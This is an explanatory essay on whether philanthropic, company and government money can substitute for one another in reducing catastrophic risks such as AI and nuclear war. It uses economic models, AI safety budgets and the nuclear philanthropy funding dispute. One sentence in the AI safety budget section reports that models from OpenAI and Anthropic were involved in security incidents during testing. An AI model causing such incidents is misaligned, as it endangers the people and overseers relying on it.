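# Whether philanthropic, private and government funding are interchangeable for reducing catastrophic risk

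## What it means for funding sources to be interchangeable

Philanthropists, companies and governments all pay for work meant to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, an asteroid strike or the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Philanthropic funding is money that people or foundations give without expecting a financial return. Company funding is money that a firm spends from its own budget, including on the safety of its own products. Government funding comes from public budgets. People who plan giving in this area disagree about whether money from one source can replace money from another, and the answer affects how much good they should expect one more donation to do.

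Suppose a donor has $1 million for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing large-scale harm. An AI company already employs a safety team, and a government institute already tests the company's models. The donor could fund more tests of the same kind, research that neither the company nor the institute does, or a group that lobbies the government to spend more. If she funds the tests, her effect on risk depends on how the company and the government respond. If a dollar has the same effect whoever provides it, her $1 million adds to a large total and achieves whatever the next $1 million from any source would. If the company would have paid for the tests anyway, she has saved it $1 million and reduced very little risk. If her results persuade a legislature to triple the institute's budget, the tests themselves may be the smallest part of her effect.

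### Why every funder pays for too little

A lower chance of catastrophe is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. Nobody can sell pandemic prevention, for example, because people who refuse to pay are protected too. So each funder has a reason to count only its own share of the benefit and hope that others will pay the rest of the cost.

Suppose a research project costs $1 million and would cut the world's expected losses from AI accidents by $20 million. A company that would bear 2% of those losses would gain $400,000 from the project, and a country that would bear 4% would gain $800,000. Both would turn it down if they considered only their own gains, even though the project is worth twenty times its cost. In general, a self-interested funder stops spending when its own gain from the last dollar has fallen to a dollar. For the world as a whole, spending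 should continue much further, until everyone's combined gain from the last dollar has fallen to a dollar.

Companies pay in full for some safety work because it isn't a public good. A chatbot that gives customers dangerous advice is hard to sell, so fixing it is an ordinary business cost. Companies underfund work whose benefits go to strangers. This shortfall is worse for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents because a firm can lose at most everything it owns. A disaster that does ten times as much damage as the firm could pay for costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it.

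Governments can use taxes to overcome free riding among their own citizens, but not between countries, because each country benefits from what the others spend. Future generations also benefit from this spending but cannot vote for it.

Philanthropists can also underfund risk reduction, even though a donor who cares about strangers counts strangers' gains. Each donor's budget is small relative to the risk, and donors also wait for one another. Someone who cares only that the work happens is just as content if another foundation pays for it and leaves her free to buy malaria nets. AI safety has few large donors. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, wrote that philanthropic funding for the field was concentrated in itself and its largest funding partner, the foundation Good Ventures. It also wrote that the field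 remained underfunded for the size of the risk. Coefficient Giving recruits donors, so it has an obvious reason to think so, but underfunding is also what one would expect of a public good.

If the company and the government each pay only until their own needs are met, the donor's $1 million may meet some of those needs for them, and they may then pay less.

### Three questions inside one word

The question of whether funding sources are interchangeable can be about effect, movement or response, and the answer can be yes for one and no for another.

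Funding sources are interchangeable in effect if one more dollar from each would reduce risk by the same amount. This marginal value can differ from the average over all dollars spent. A testing institute might spend its first $10 million discovering that every model on the market will help with a cyberattack, and its next $10 million mostly confirming it. The average over the $20 million would then overstate the value of the next grant. Marginal values differ even within philanthropy. Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend to outside donors grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety, partly because Good Ventures declines some kinds of grantee. Coefficient Giving is estimating the value of its own recommendations, for people it hopes will give, but its explanation is plausible because work that the dominant funder won't pay for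 is likely to stay undone.

Government funding has different limitations. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that public bodies struggle to recruit experts in testing AI, who can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But the UK's AI Security Institute lists pre-release access to leading models among its resources, and a small charity with the same budget would find that access hard to get.

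Money is fungible if its holder can move it from one use to another without loss. Coefficient Giving argues that money is less fungible in policy work than in, say, delivering services to the poor, because a group's funders affect how others see it. The same sum buys more influence for a right-of-centre think tank if it comes from identifiably right-of-centre donors, and for a group working on European policy if it comes from European donors.

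Public money does move, but slowly and by political decision. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal science agency. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut NIST's total funding from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, excluding projects that Congress directs, and would end a $175.0 million programme for small manufacturers. The House markup kept that programme at $175.0 million. Donors cannot move money between these budget lines.

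Interchangeability also depends on response, meaning whether one funder's spending changes another's. One funder's spending can cause another to spend less, which is called crowding out, or more, which is called crowding in. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* (October 2025) that each £1 of public money for research and development draws in a further £2 of private investment on average. That average covers research of every kind, most of it with commercial uses, and there is no particular reason to expect the same average for work on catastrophic risk.

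Two kinds of funding are substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal value of the other, and complements if it raises it. Unlike crowding out, neither relation requires anyone to change a budget. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, a test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, which has since become a regular part of the checks on models before release. A government institute that gets the test for free can do more with its next pound, so the two kinds of funding are complements. If the donor and the institute had each paid to write the same test, their funding would have been substitutes. Crowding out would begin only if the institute heard about the donor's test and cut its own spending in response.

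### The value of one more philanthropic dollar

A single formula holds effect and response together. Let p, f and g stand for yearly philanthropic, company and government spending on a risk, and let R stand for the risk reduction that all this spending produces. The value of an extra philanthropic dollar is then:

R_p + R_f(df/dp) + R_g(dg/dp)

R_p is the direct effect, the extra risk reduction from one more philanthropic dollar if the other two budgets don't change. df/dp is the change in company spending that the dollar causes, so a value of −0.4 means the company cuts 40 cents for every dollar donors add. Multiplying df/dp by R_f, the risk reduction from one more company dollar, gives the resulting change in risk. The last term is the equivalent for government spending.

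Suppose an additional $1 million reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million when a philanthropist spends it, 5 in a million when the company does and 8 in a million when the government does. If the company responds to the donor's $1 million gift by cutting its own spending by $400,000, and the government, impressed by the results, adds $100,000, the gift reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 + 5(−0.4) + 8(0.1) = 8.8 in a million. A donor who considered only her own grant would have estimated 10 in a million.

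The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Consider a case without the government, in which the company cuts a full dollar for each dollar given. If company money was as effective as the donor's, the gift achieves nothing, because it adds 10 units and the cut removes 10. If company money was worth only 5, half the gift's effect remains. Displacement therefore does the most damage when the dollars are equally effective, so someone who believes that all dollars are alike has the most reason to worry about crowding out.

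Suppose the donor instead pays an advocacy group, with a direct effect of only 1 unit, and the government spends an extra $3 million as a result. The gift is then worth 1 + 8(3), or 25 units. The grant's leverage, meaning the spending by others that it brings about per dollar granted, is 3. If the leverage were 0.1, the gift would be worth only 1.8 units. Much of the disagreement about philanthropy and government is about the size of this leverage, which nobody can observe directly because it depends on what the government would have done otherwise.

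That is hard to judge in practice. In October 2026 the UK government promised its AI Security Institute an additional £120 million ($161 million). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the plans with growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. By then, philanthropists had been funding AI policy work for years. Only the part of the £120 million that the government would not have promised without their funding belongs in dg/dp, and the incidents may well explain most of the £120 million.

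If philanthropy influences a government, and the government's spending or rules then influence a company, that indirect effect also counts towards df/dp. If a company cuts its safety budget because donors have done the work, and spends the savings on building more powerful systems faster, it adds to the risk as well as withdrawing protection. The company term should then include both effects, and the loss is larger than a calculation using R_f alone would show.

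The marginal value R_p depends on the other two budgets. It falls as f or g grows if the budgets are substitutes, and rises if they are complements. Fungibility also matters, because money that can move freely tends to go to the best remaining use, which brings the three marginal values closer together. Where money can't move, they can stay far apart for years.

A donor's gift may not raise p by exactly the amount given, either. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. If one of these organisations has $2 million from other sources, it can accept almost $2 million from Good Ventures. A new $1 million from another donor lets it accept almost $1 million more. If Good Ventures gives that much, philanthropic spending on the organisation rises by nearly $2 million. But if Good Ventures would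 otherwise have given its share to another AI safety group, total philanthropic spending on AI safety, p, rises by only $1 million.

### What each source spends on AI safety

Figures for p, f and g in AI safety are patchy. The best recent basis for estimating philanthropic funding is a ratio from Coefficient Giving, which put climate philanthropy at about $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated this to be roughly 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for the latter, a rough range because it combines two different years and depends on which grants count as "safety and security".

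The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate implied by the October announcement. It separately lists more than £15 million in research grants and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. A year earlier, DSIT had allocated the institute £240 million over the spending period ending in 2029/30, or £60 million a year if the allocation covers four years. The additional £120 million is equal to half that allocation, but the government's announcement, as reported by Hürriyet Daily News, gave no spending period.

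CAISI is much smaller. FedScoop puts its fiscal 2026 funding at $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, while Gates and Szakal's slide gives $11.0 million. A bill to make the centre permanent in law would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told the July hearing that he expects the centre to need closer to $100 million. None of this was settled by mid-November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had the relevant spending bill in draft, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

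Company spending is the main unknown, because the leading AI developers do not publish their total spending on safety. Outsiders can estimate staff costs from the number of safety staff, but this leaves out the computing time those staff use, which may cost more. Even if companies published a total, it would depend on what they counted as safety spending. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product. Depending on how much of that training cost counts as safety, company funding could be lower than philanthropic funding or many times higher.

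| Source | Latest figure | Date | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | About $450–750 million a year, derived from Coefficient Giving's ratio | 2024 | Everything since, including the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
| Companies | Undisclosed | – | Nearly everything; only scattered pledges are public |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, from the AI Security Institute | June 2026 | Computing access, the £120 million promised in October 2026, and other UK bodies |
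| US CAISI | $10 million in FedScoop, $11.0 million in Gates and Szakal | Fiscal 2026 | Other federal work on AI safety, and any increase for fiscal 2027 |

On these figures, the donor's $1 million equals about a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget and roughly 0.2% of yearly philanthropic spending. Her share of all spending is unknown because the company row is blank.

The rows also overlap. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the AI Security Institute, and Microsoft also pledged support, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A new British biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK. Credits are hard to value because a company can usually supply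 its own product for less than the listed price. Philanthropic money can also end up in companies. Coefficient Giving supported Theorem, which began as a research nonprofit and is now a startup that develops ways to check that AI-written code is correct.

Classifying money by whose budget it comes from removes most of the confusion. OpenAI's £5.6 million then counts as company funding, even though a public body distributes it. The hardest case is a foundation that owns part of an AI company, as the OpenAI Foundation does. Its grants are philanthropic, but its wealth depends on the company's success, and it may be able to use its ownership to change the company's safety spending without making a grant.

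### Four views

People who agree on every figure above can still disagree about the donor's million because they expect different values for the terms of the formula. On the pooled view, a dollar reduces risk by the same amount whoever spends it, so the donor should add up all spending on a risk and ask how much work remains. On the distinct-roles view, each kind of funder can buy things that the others cannot, so a large budget in one place may do nothing to fill a gap in another. On the replacement view, much philanthropic safety work replaces work that companies would have paid for, so df/dp is near −1 for that work. On the leverage view, philanthropy's main value is in changing what governments spend and do, so the donor should focus on R_g(dg/dp).

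## The view that money counts the same whoever spends it

A theorem in economics gives a strong reason to hold this view. If donors care only about how much of a public good exists, the total they provide doesn't depend on which of them holds the money, because each adjusts her gifts to the others'. Warr proved this in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (1983), and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended it in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). Economists call the result neutrality.

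### Two donors who cancel each other out

Suppose Ana and Beth each have $30 million to divide between pandemic prevention and private spending. Each wants to maximize x × G, where x is the amount she keeps and G is their combined giving to prevention. Giving one more dollar moves a dollar from x to G, which is worth doing as long as x is larger than G. So each donor gives until the amount she keeps equals their combined giving.

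If Ana and Beth each have $30 million and give $10 million to prevention, each keeps $20 million and prevention gets $20 million. With these amounts, neither wants to change her gift. If $5 million of Beth's wealth then moves to Ana, Ana has $35 million and raises her gift to $15 million, while Beth has $25 million and cuts hers to $5 million. Each still keeps $20 million, and prevention still gets $20 million.

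Warr's proof shows that this doesn't depend on the numbers. The amount a donor wants to keep depends only on the total G, so call it a(G) for Ana and b(G) for Beth. Whatever a donor doesn't keep, she gives:

Ana's wealth − Ana's gift = a(G)

Beth's wealth − Beth's gift = b(G)

Adding the two lines gives:

combined wealth − G = a(G) + b(G)

This last equation determines G from the donors' combined wealth, so G doesn't depend on how they divide that wealth between them. This holds even if the donors have different tastes. If Beth cares more about pandemics and gives until she keeps only half as much as the prevention total, that total is $24 million both before and after the transfer.

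Total spending on prevention also stays the same when a government taxes the donors to fund it. If the government in the original example taxes each donor $4 million and spends the $8 million on prevention, each donor has $26 million left and gives $6 million instead of $10 million. Prevention gets $8 million from the government and $12 million from the donors, which is $20 million again. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* reach the same result for two donors with different tastes, as long as both go on giving.

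If this described the real world, arguing about whether public or philanthropic money should pay for something would be pointless. But the same reasoning also implies that giving is worth less, because other donors respond by cutting their own gifts. Suppose Ana gives $1 million more than she otherwise would. Beth sees a larger total and gives $500,000 less, so the total rises by only half of Ana's extra gift. If the government instead raises its $8 million from people who give nothing to prevention, Ana and Beth together cut their gifts by about $5.3 million, and only a third of the public money adds to the total. With nine donors like them, only a tenth of the public money would add to the total.

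A donor who counts all funding together because she thinks other funders care about the same total should therefore discount the value of her gift both for the size of that total and for any cuts other funders make in response.

### Where the theorem breaks down

Neutrality holds up fairly well in the laboratory. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experimental test of Warr's theorem in which income was unexpectedly moved between members of a group. The group's total contribution didn't change, as the theorem predicts, although individuals adjusted their contributions by less than predicted. The theorem's assumptions are much harder to meet outside the laboratory.

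This holds only if everyone who gains or loses money already gives enough to absorb the change. Suppose the government taxes Ana and Beth $12 million each and spends the $24 million on prevention. Both stop giving, because each has $18 million left and prevention already has more than that. The total rises from $20 million to $24 million, since donors who give nothing can't cut any further. Bergstrom and colleagues found that small transfers among givers don't affect the total, but larger ones change who gives, which changes the total.

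This matters a great deal in catastrophic risk, where budgets are very unequal. Philanthropists gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security in the late 2010s. Had governments added $1 billion a year, philanthropists could have offset at most 4.7% of it, by ending all their funding. A government with a budget in the billions could easily cut $1 million when a donor gives $1 million, so a donor can't assume that her gift will increase total spending.

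The theorem also assumes that donors get nothing from giving itself, so they are just as happy if someone else pays. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that this model fits ordinary charity badly, because it predicts that the share of people who give will shrink to zero as the economy grows. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990), Andreoni added a second motive, the "warm glow" that people get from their own gift. A donor with this motive doesn't regard a government's dollar as a perfect replacement for her own, so she cuts her giving by less than a dollar for each dollar the government contributes.

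For example, suppose Ana and Beth each maximise x × G × √g, where g is the donor's own gift. Without a government, each now gives $15 million instead of $10 million. If the government taxes each $4 million and spends the $8 million on prevention, each cuts her gift by about $2.9 million instead of the full $4 million, and total spending on prevention rises by about $2.3 million.

Foundations and governments have their own versions of the warm glow. A minister wants a programme with the government's name on it, and a company wants credit for its safety work. Foundations that try to be impartial and consider only what still needs doing are probably closest to the donors in Warr's model.

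Another assumption is that everyone pays for the same thing. Warr noted that his proof doesn't carry over directly to two or more public goods. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of later work, describes when neutrality still holds with several goods. Suppose one donor funds only AI safety, another funds only biosecurity, and a third funds both. If $1 million is moved from the AI donor to the biosecurity donor, the AI donor gives $1 million less, the biosecurity donor gives $1 million more, and the third donor shifts $1 million from biosecurity to AI safety. Total funding for each cause is unchanged.

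Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and biosecurity, so a gift to one could free its money for the other. But it didn't start funding nuclear security when that field lost its largest philanthropic funder, so a gift to nuclear security wouldn't free its money for the other two fields. Such a gift also wouldn't free money for them from a defence ministry that pays for early-warning radar.

When funders want different things, their money can also be badly divided, which the total doesn't show. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, showed that voluntary giving to several public goods typically produces the wrong combination of them as well as too little overall. Work on a risk could be well funded in total while the work that would help most gets almost nothing.

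The theorem also assumes that every donor pays the same price for a unit of the public good. Suppose Beth knows the field, so her dollar buys two units of prevention while Ana's buys one. With $30 million each, they fund 30 units in total. If $5 million of wealth then moves from Beth to Ana, the total falls to about 28.3 units, because Ana's extra giving buys less prevention than Beth's cuts remove. In AI safety, a company can give its researchers access to models that outsiders don't have, while an independent evaluator may have credibility that the company lacks, so one of them can probably do any given piece of work for less money.

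Finally, funders have to see what the others are doing, and a foundation can't offset changes in company safety budgets that it never sees.

Full neutrality is therefore unlikely between companies, governments and philanthropists, and measured crowding out is usually well below dollar for dollar. Neutrality is much more plausible between two foundations that fund the same organisations for the same reasons. The case for pooling all three kinds of money has to rest on diminishing returns instead.

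### Logarithmic returns

Even if no funder reacts to another, the total spent can still matter, because people tend to pay for the best projects first. The usual rule of thumb is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending achieves the same amount. Going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposed this rule in *The law of logarithmic returns* for fields that contain many different one-off problems, such as a branch of research or lobbying for a range of related policies.

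If T is total spending on the risk and k is a constant, the rule says:

risk reduction = k × ln(T)

value of one more dollar = k / T

So the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total spent. If two risks have the same k, and people spend $10 million a year on one and $1 billion on the other, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much when spent on the first.

Cotton-Barratt derived the logarithmic relationship between spending and benefit from the way problems vary in difficulty. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. If people solve the easy ones first, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. If harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones, each group brings the same benefit at ten times the cost of the one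 before, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

The result depends only a little on how people choose problems. Cotton-Barratt tried a case with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. On a logarithmic curve, the value of extra effort would fall by a factor of 2 as total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. When people worked on every unsolved problem at once, it fell by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

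Some evidence for the rule comes from outside such models. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady pace while the resources for science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the US have followed a similar pattern. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, but so could other things, such as stricter rules for approving drugs.

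The logarithmic rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field's development. Cotton-Barratt mentions work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that measured progress by the number of first-rate contributors and found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields but something closer to a square root in new ones. Halving a field's funding raises the value of the next dollar by about 41% under a square root, compared with 100% under a logarithm. This difference matters for AI safety because it is a young field.

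The important assumption about who pays is that all funders work through the same list of problems. If a health ministry has already paid for the cheap and useful projects, a foundation that arrives later has to choose from what remains, so the ministry's money belongs in T. But if the ministry was never willing to fund half the list, the foundation can learn very little from the ministry's spending about how good the remaining projects in that half are.

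### How 80,000 Hours counts the money

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has built a scoring system based on diminishing returns. Its article *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* estimates the good done by one more dollar by multiplying three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem were solved. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the direct effort would solve. Neglectedness is higher the less people already spend on the problem.

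80,000 Hours' neglectedness score falls by two points for each tenfold rise in spending. A problem that gets $10 million a year scores 8, one that gets $100 million scores 6, and one that gets $1 billion scores 4. To calculate the score, 80,000 Hours adds up all direct annual spending on the problem, without distinguishing between government, company and philanthropic money.

When 80,000 Hours adds up spending on a problem, it usually counts only groups that are consciously working on that problem. It leaves out what it calls indirect effort, which comes from groups that are pursuing their own interests or working on something nearby. For example, few people do research aimed directly at preventing the causes of ageing, but all of biomedicine answers related questions and probably produces most of the progress. A pandemic-preparedness office in a health ministry would count as direct effort,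 while a drug company developing antivirals to sell would mostly be indirect. An AI company's safety team is harder to classify, because it works on the problem deliberately but also helps the company sell a better product.

80,000 Hours accounts for indirect effort by adjusting the solvability score rather than the neglectedness score. It lowers solvability on the grounds that other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A donor could instead count every dollar but give less weight to poorly aimed ones. Either method should give about the same answer, as long as she uses the same definition of effort for neglectedness and solvability.

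A donor can easily break this condition without noticing. Suppose a problem receives $47 million of philanthropic spending and $4.04 billion of spending from all sources, and doubling the philanthropy would solve 0.1% of the problem. That is about 0.002% per extra $1 million. If the donor counts the $4.04 billion instead, she has to estimate what doubling that total would achieve, and the two methods agree only if the answer is 8.6%. If she keeps the 0.1% and changes only the total, her estimate per extra $1 million falls by a factor of 86, although she has learned nothing new about what her gift would do.

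Pooling all sources of funding guards against making a problem look neglected by defining it too narrowly. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one, as fighting malaria does next to global health as a whole. Someone could keep narrowing the definition until nobody is working on the problem. At the extreme, any one poor person whom no charity has reached becomes a completely neglected cause, even though helping her does no more good than helping her neighbour. "Philanthropically funded nuclear policy" could be too narrow in this way, or it could describe a distinct type of work that is short of money.

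### The dispute over nuclear money

The MacArthur Foundation was for years the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, and its grants supported programmes that led to the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the US paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. In its last years in the field, it made a large bet on reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that can fuel a bomb. The timing was poor, as the US left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Outside evaluators commissioned by the foundation could not see a clear path from the strategy to its long-term goals. MacArthur then decided to leave nuclear security and made its final grants in the field in 2023.

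Its departure removed about 32% of the field's philanthropic funding. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had estimated that funding at about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. Estimates from 2023 put the remaining funding at $30–40 million. Fundraisers for the field often pointed out that *Oppenheimer*, the 2023 film about the making of the atomic bomb, had cost $100 million. AI safety philanthropy was more than ten times as large in 2024.

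Other donors did not fill the gap. The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had planned to give about $10 million a year, but FTX collapsed in 2022. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, had hired two specialists to run a nuclear programme that had only about $500,000 to allocate in 2023.

Supporters of nuclear philanthropy concluded that the value of an extra donation must have risen sharply. One critic replied that philanthropy is a tiny part of the money spent on reducing nuclear risk. 80,000 Hours' profile of nuclear war had guessed that total spending was between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. The critic treated these figures as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of high values, and took its mean, $4.04 billion. On that estimate, losing all $47 million of philanthropic funding would reduce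 total spending by only 1.16%.

On 80,000 Hours' scale, $47 million scores about 6.7 for neglectedness and $4.04 billion scores about 2.8, a gap of 3.9 points. 80,000 Hours says it is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their total scores differ by 4 points or more, so the choice of whose money to count could almost decide the comparison by itself.

The supporters first objected that the $4.04 billion came from a range that was guessed, without a source. 80,000 Hours had reasoned that each nuclear power probably spends billions on the diplomacy, intelligence and military work that prevent nuclear war, and that some of the US weapons budget goes on control, safety and the detection of attacks. That seems likely, but the $4.04 billion is still a guess, because it is the mean of a distribution fitted to two guesses. The critic replied that it was less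 than 5% of the $82.9 billion spent on maintaining and modernising nuclear weapons in 2022, so it wasn't obviously too high. The philanthropic figure is also uncertain, since 80,000 Hours put it at $57–190 million for 2021, well above the Founders Pledge average for the preceding years.

The supporters' deeper objection was that official money funds different work. Several US defence bodies fund outside research on nuclear weapons, as do contractors, some of whom give to think tanks that then support the latest weapons systems. According to the supporters, this money mostly backs existing programmes and conventional wisdom, because officials follow their own agencies' incentives. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A defence department has little reason to pay an outsider to argue that its new missile makes war more likely, whereas a foundation might do so.

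The critic disagreed, arguing that one can find projects that nobody funds for any problem, and that this doesn't show they are good. There may be reasons not to fund them that outsiders can't see. He argued that if returns diminish across the whole field, the natural starting assumption is that the best philanthropic projects are about as good as the best remaining government ones, since governments would otherwise fund the philanthropic projects themselves.

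This last step is the weakest part of the pooled case. It assumes that governments look for the cheapest way to reduce global risk and will accept whatever that turns out to be. Free riding between countries already makes that unlikely, and governments are even less likely to pay for criticism of themselves. The supporters' best examples were advising, challenging and lobbying governments, which a government cannot easily fund for itself. They added that philanthropy may become more valuable, rather than less as in the pooled calculation, when public money grows without reducing the risk but outsiders can still influence how it is spent.

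The critic has a stronger case when he argues that neglect doesn't prove value. 80,000 Hours agrees that neglectedness is a good sign only when other people have neglected a problem for bad reasons. Some observers thought MacArthur had left because its grants weren't achieving enough. If so, its departure would be better evidence of how hard the problem is than of how much good the next donor could do. But the evaluation covered only the work on bomb materials and included a warning against applying its findings to the rest of the field, and people familiar with the decision thought the reasons were internal politics and changing priorities. Most of the experts who called the gap a great opportunity worked for organisations that wanted the money, so their view isn't conclusive either.

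### How much of a government dollar belongs in the pool

Halving nuclear philanthropy, a cut of $23.5 million, shows the size of the disagreement. If all $4.04 billion in funding forms one pool with logarithmic returns, the value of the next philanthropic dollar rises by about 0.6%. If philanthropy is a separate pool with the same kind of returns, that value doubles.

Neither side has to take such an extreme position. Let p be philanthropic spending, let g be official spending, and let w be the share of each official dollar that does work a philanthropist would otherwise want to pay for. The value of the next philanthropic dollar is then:

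k / (p + w × g)

With w = 1 this is the pooled view, and with w = 0 only philanthropy counts. Taking p as $47 million and g as the other $3,993 million gives these results:

| Share of official money that counts (w) | Relevant pool before the cut | Relevant pool after philanthropy halves | Rise in the value of the next philanthropic dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4,040 million | $4,017 million | 0.6% |
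| 10% | $446 million | $423 million | 5.6% |
| 1% | $87 million | $63 million | 37% |
| 0% | $47 million | $23.5 million | 100% |

Just 1.2% of official spending equals everything philanthropists give, so even a small overlap in the work they fund matters. Supporters of nuclear philanthropy therefore need to show that nearly all official money, not just most of it, goes to other kinds of work. The critic needs to show some overlap, but far less than full overlap would make the loss of a philanthropic funder look minor.

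Official spending can be valuable even when w is low, because w measures only how much that spending uses up opportunities a foundation could have funded. Early-warning systems and hotlines between leaders may do more to prevent a nuclear war than all think tanks combined, but paying for them mostly leaves those opportunities open, because no foundation would have bought a radar network. Official grants for academic research on nuclear policy are different, since a foundation might well have paid for the same study.

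For this reason, 0.6% is almost certainly too low for independent policy research. A doubling is probably too high, because it assumes that official funders pay for no such research, and some do fund it. The range is still very wide, but better evidence could narrow it.

The most direct evidence would come from going line by line through the budgets of the official programmes that make up the billions and counting how much goes to work that foundations also fund. The $4.04 billion figure can't show this, because nobody calculated it from actual programmes.

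Another test is what happened to the projects of MacArthur's former grantees after 2023. If defence departments, energy laboratories or foreign ministries took over many of them, public and philanthropic funders were willing to support the same projects. If the projects closed and their staff left the field, the two groups had largely different priorities. Someone would also have to judge whether the closed projects were any good, since a poor project would not need replacing.

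Grantmakers could also test this view by looking at the proposals they reject. With logarithmic returns, losing 32% of philanthropic funding should raise the value of the next grant by about 47% if philanthropy is its own pool, but by only about 0.4% if all funding counts the same. A grantmaker who scored proposals the same way before and after MacArthur left could check whether the best ones she had to reject had become noticeably better. Her scores would not show a 0.4% change, but they might show a 47% change, provided she scored the proposals before she knew which answer would help her raise money.

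## The view that each kind of funder can buy things the others cannot

Supporters of nuclear philanthropy were defending one case of the more general distinct-roles view. People who hold this view argue that law, access and reputation limit each kind of funder differently, so a donor should look for work that the others can't or won't pay for.

| Funder | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
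| Governments | Tax, regulate, sign treaties, use classified information | Yearly budgets, procurement rules, public pay scales, elections |
| Companies | Change their own models, open them to outsiders, lend computing power and engineers | Owners who expect a return, rivals who may not bear the same costs |
| Philanthropists | Decide within days, pay critics, back projects that will probably fail | No power to compel anyone, small budgets, few large donors |

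### Governments and their voters

Only governments can force a company to comply. Illinois's governor signed such a law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), from January 2028 it will require companies that develop the most advanced AI and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. A donor could offer to pay for the same audits but couldn't make a company open its records to the auditor.

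But governments often spend slowly. They have to follow procurement rules, in addition to the yearly budgets and public pay scales that hold CAISI back. During the US-funded programme to secure Soviet weapons, the environmental group Bellona reported that a shipment of fencing was stuck in its crates. Sam Nunn, one of the two senators who created the programme, called this an example of its bureaucratic obstacles.

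Congress could fix a procurement rule, but elections are a deeper problem, because voters may not reward a government for preventing a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data on US counties from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote share of the president's party in each county with federal spending there over the previous three years on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They looked at changes within each county over time, so a county that always votes Republican couldn't drive the result, and they removed national swings.

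Voters rewarded disaster relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Voters responded to payments that went directly to individuals, but not to collective relief such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term.

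Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next four-year election cycle and about $15 over its whole life. Their standard error implies a range of about $3 to $27 for the lifetime figure. That figure is also an average, so the next project might prevent less damage per dollar. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

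The study was observational, and counties that had voted for the president's party also received more relief. Some of the link between relief and votes could therefore exist because votes attracted relief, although Healy and Malhotra adjusted for earlier votes. The finding probably applies even more strongly to engineered pandemics or AI accidents than to floods, because voters are more familiar with floods.

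If voters oppose preparedness spending, public education might change their minds. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study which found that people opposed this spending because they lacked information about its advantages or misunderstood them, not because they had never experienced a disaster. It is awkward for a government to teach voters to reward it for preparing, but a foundation does not stand for election and can pay for that education.

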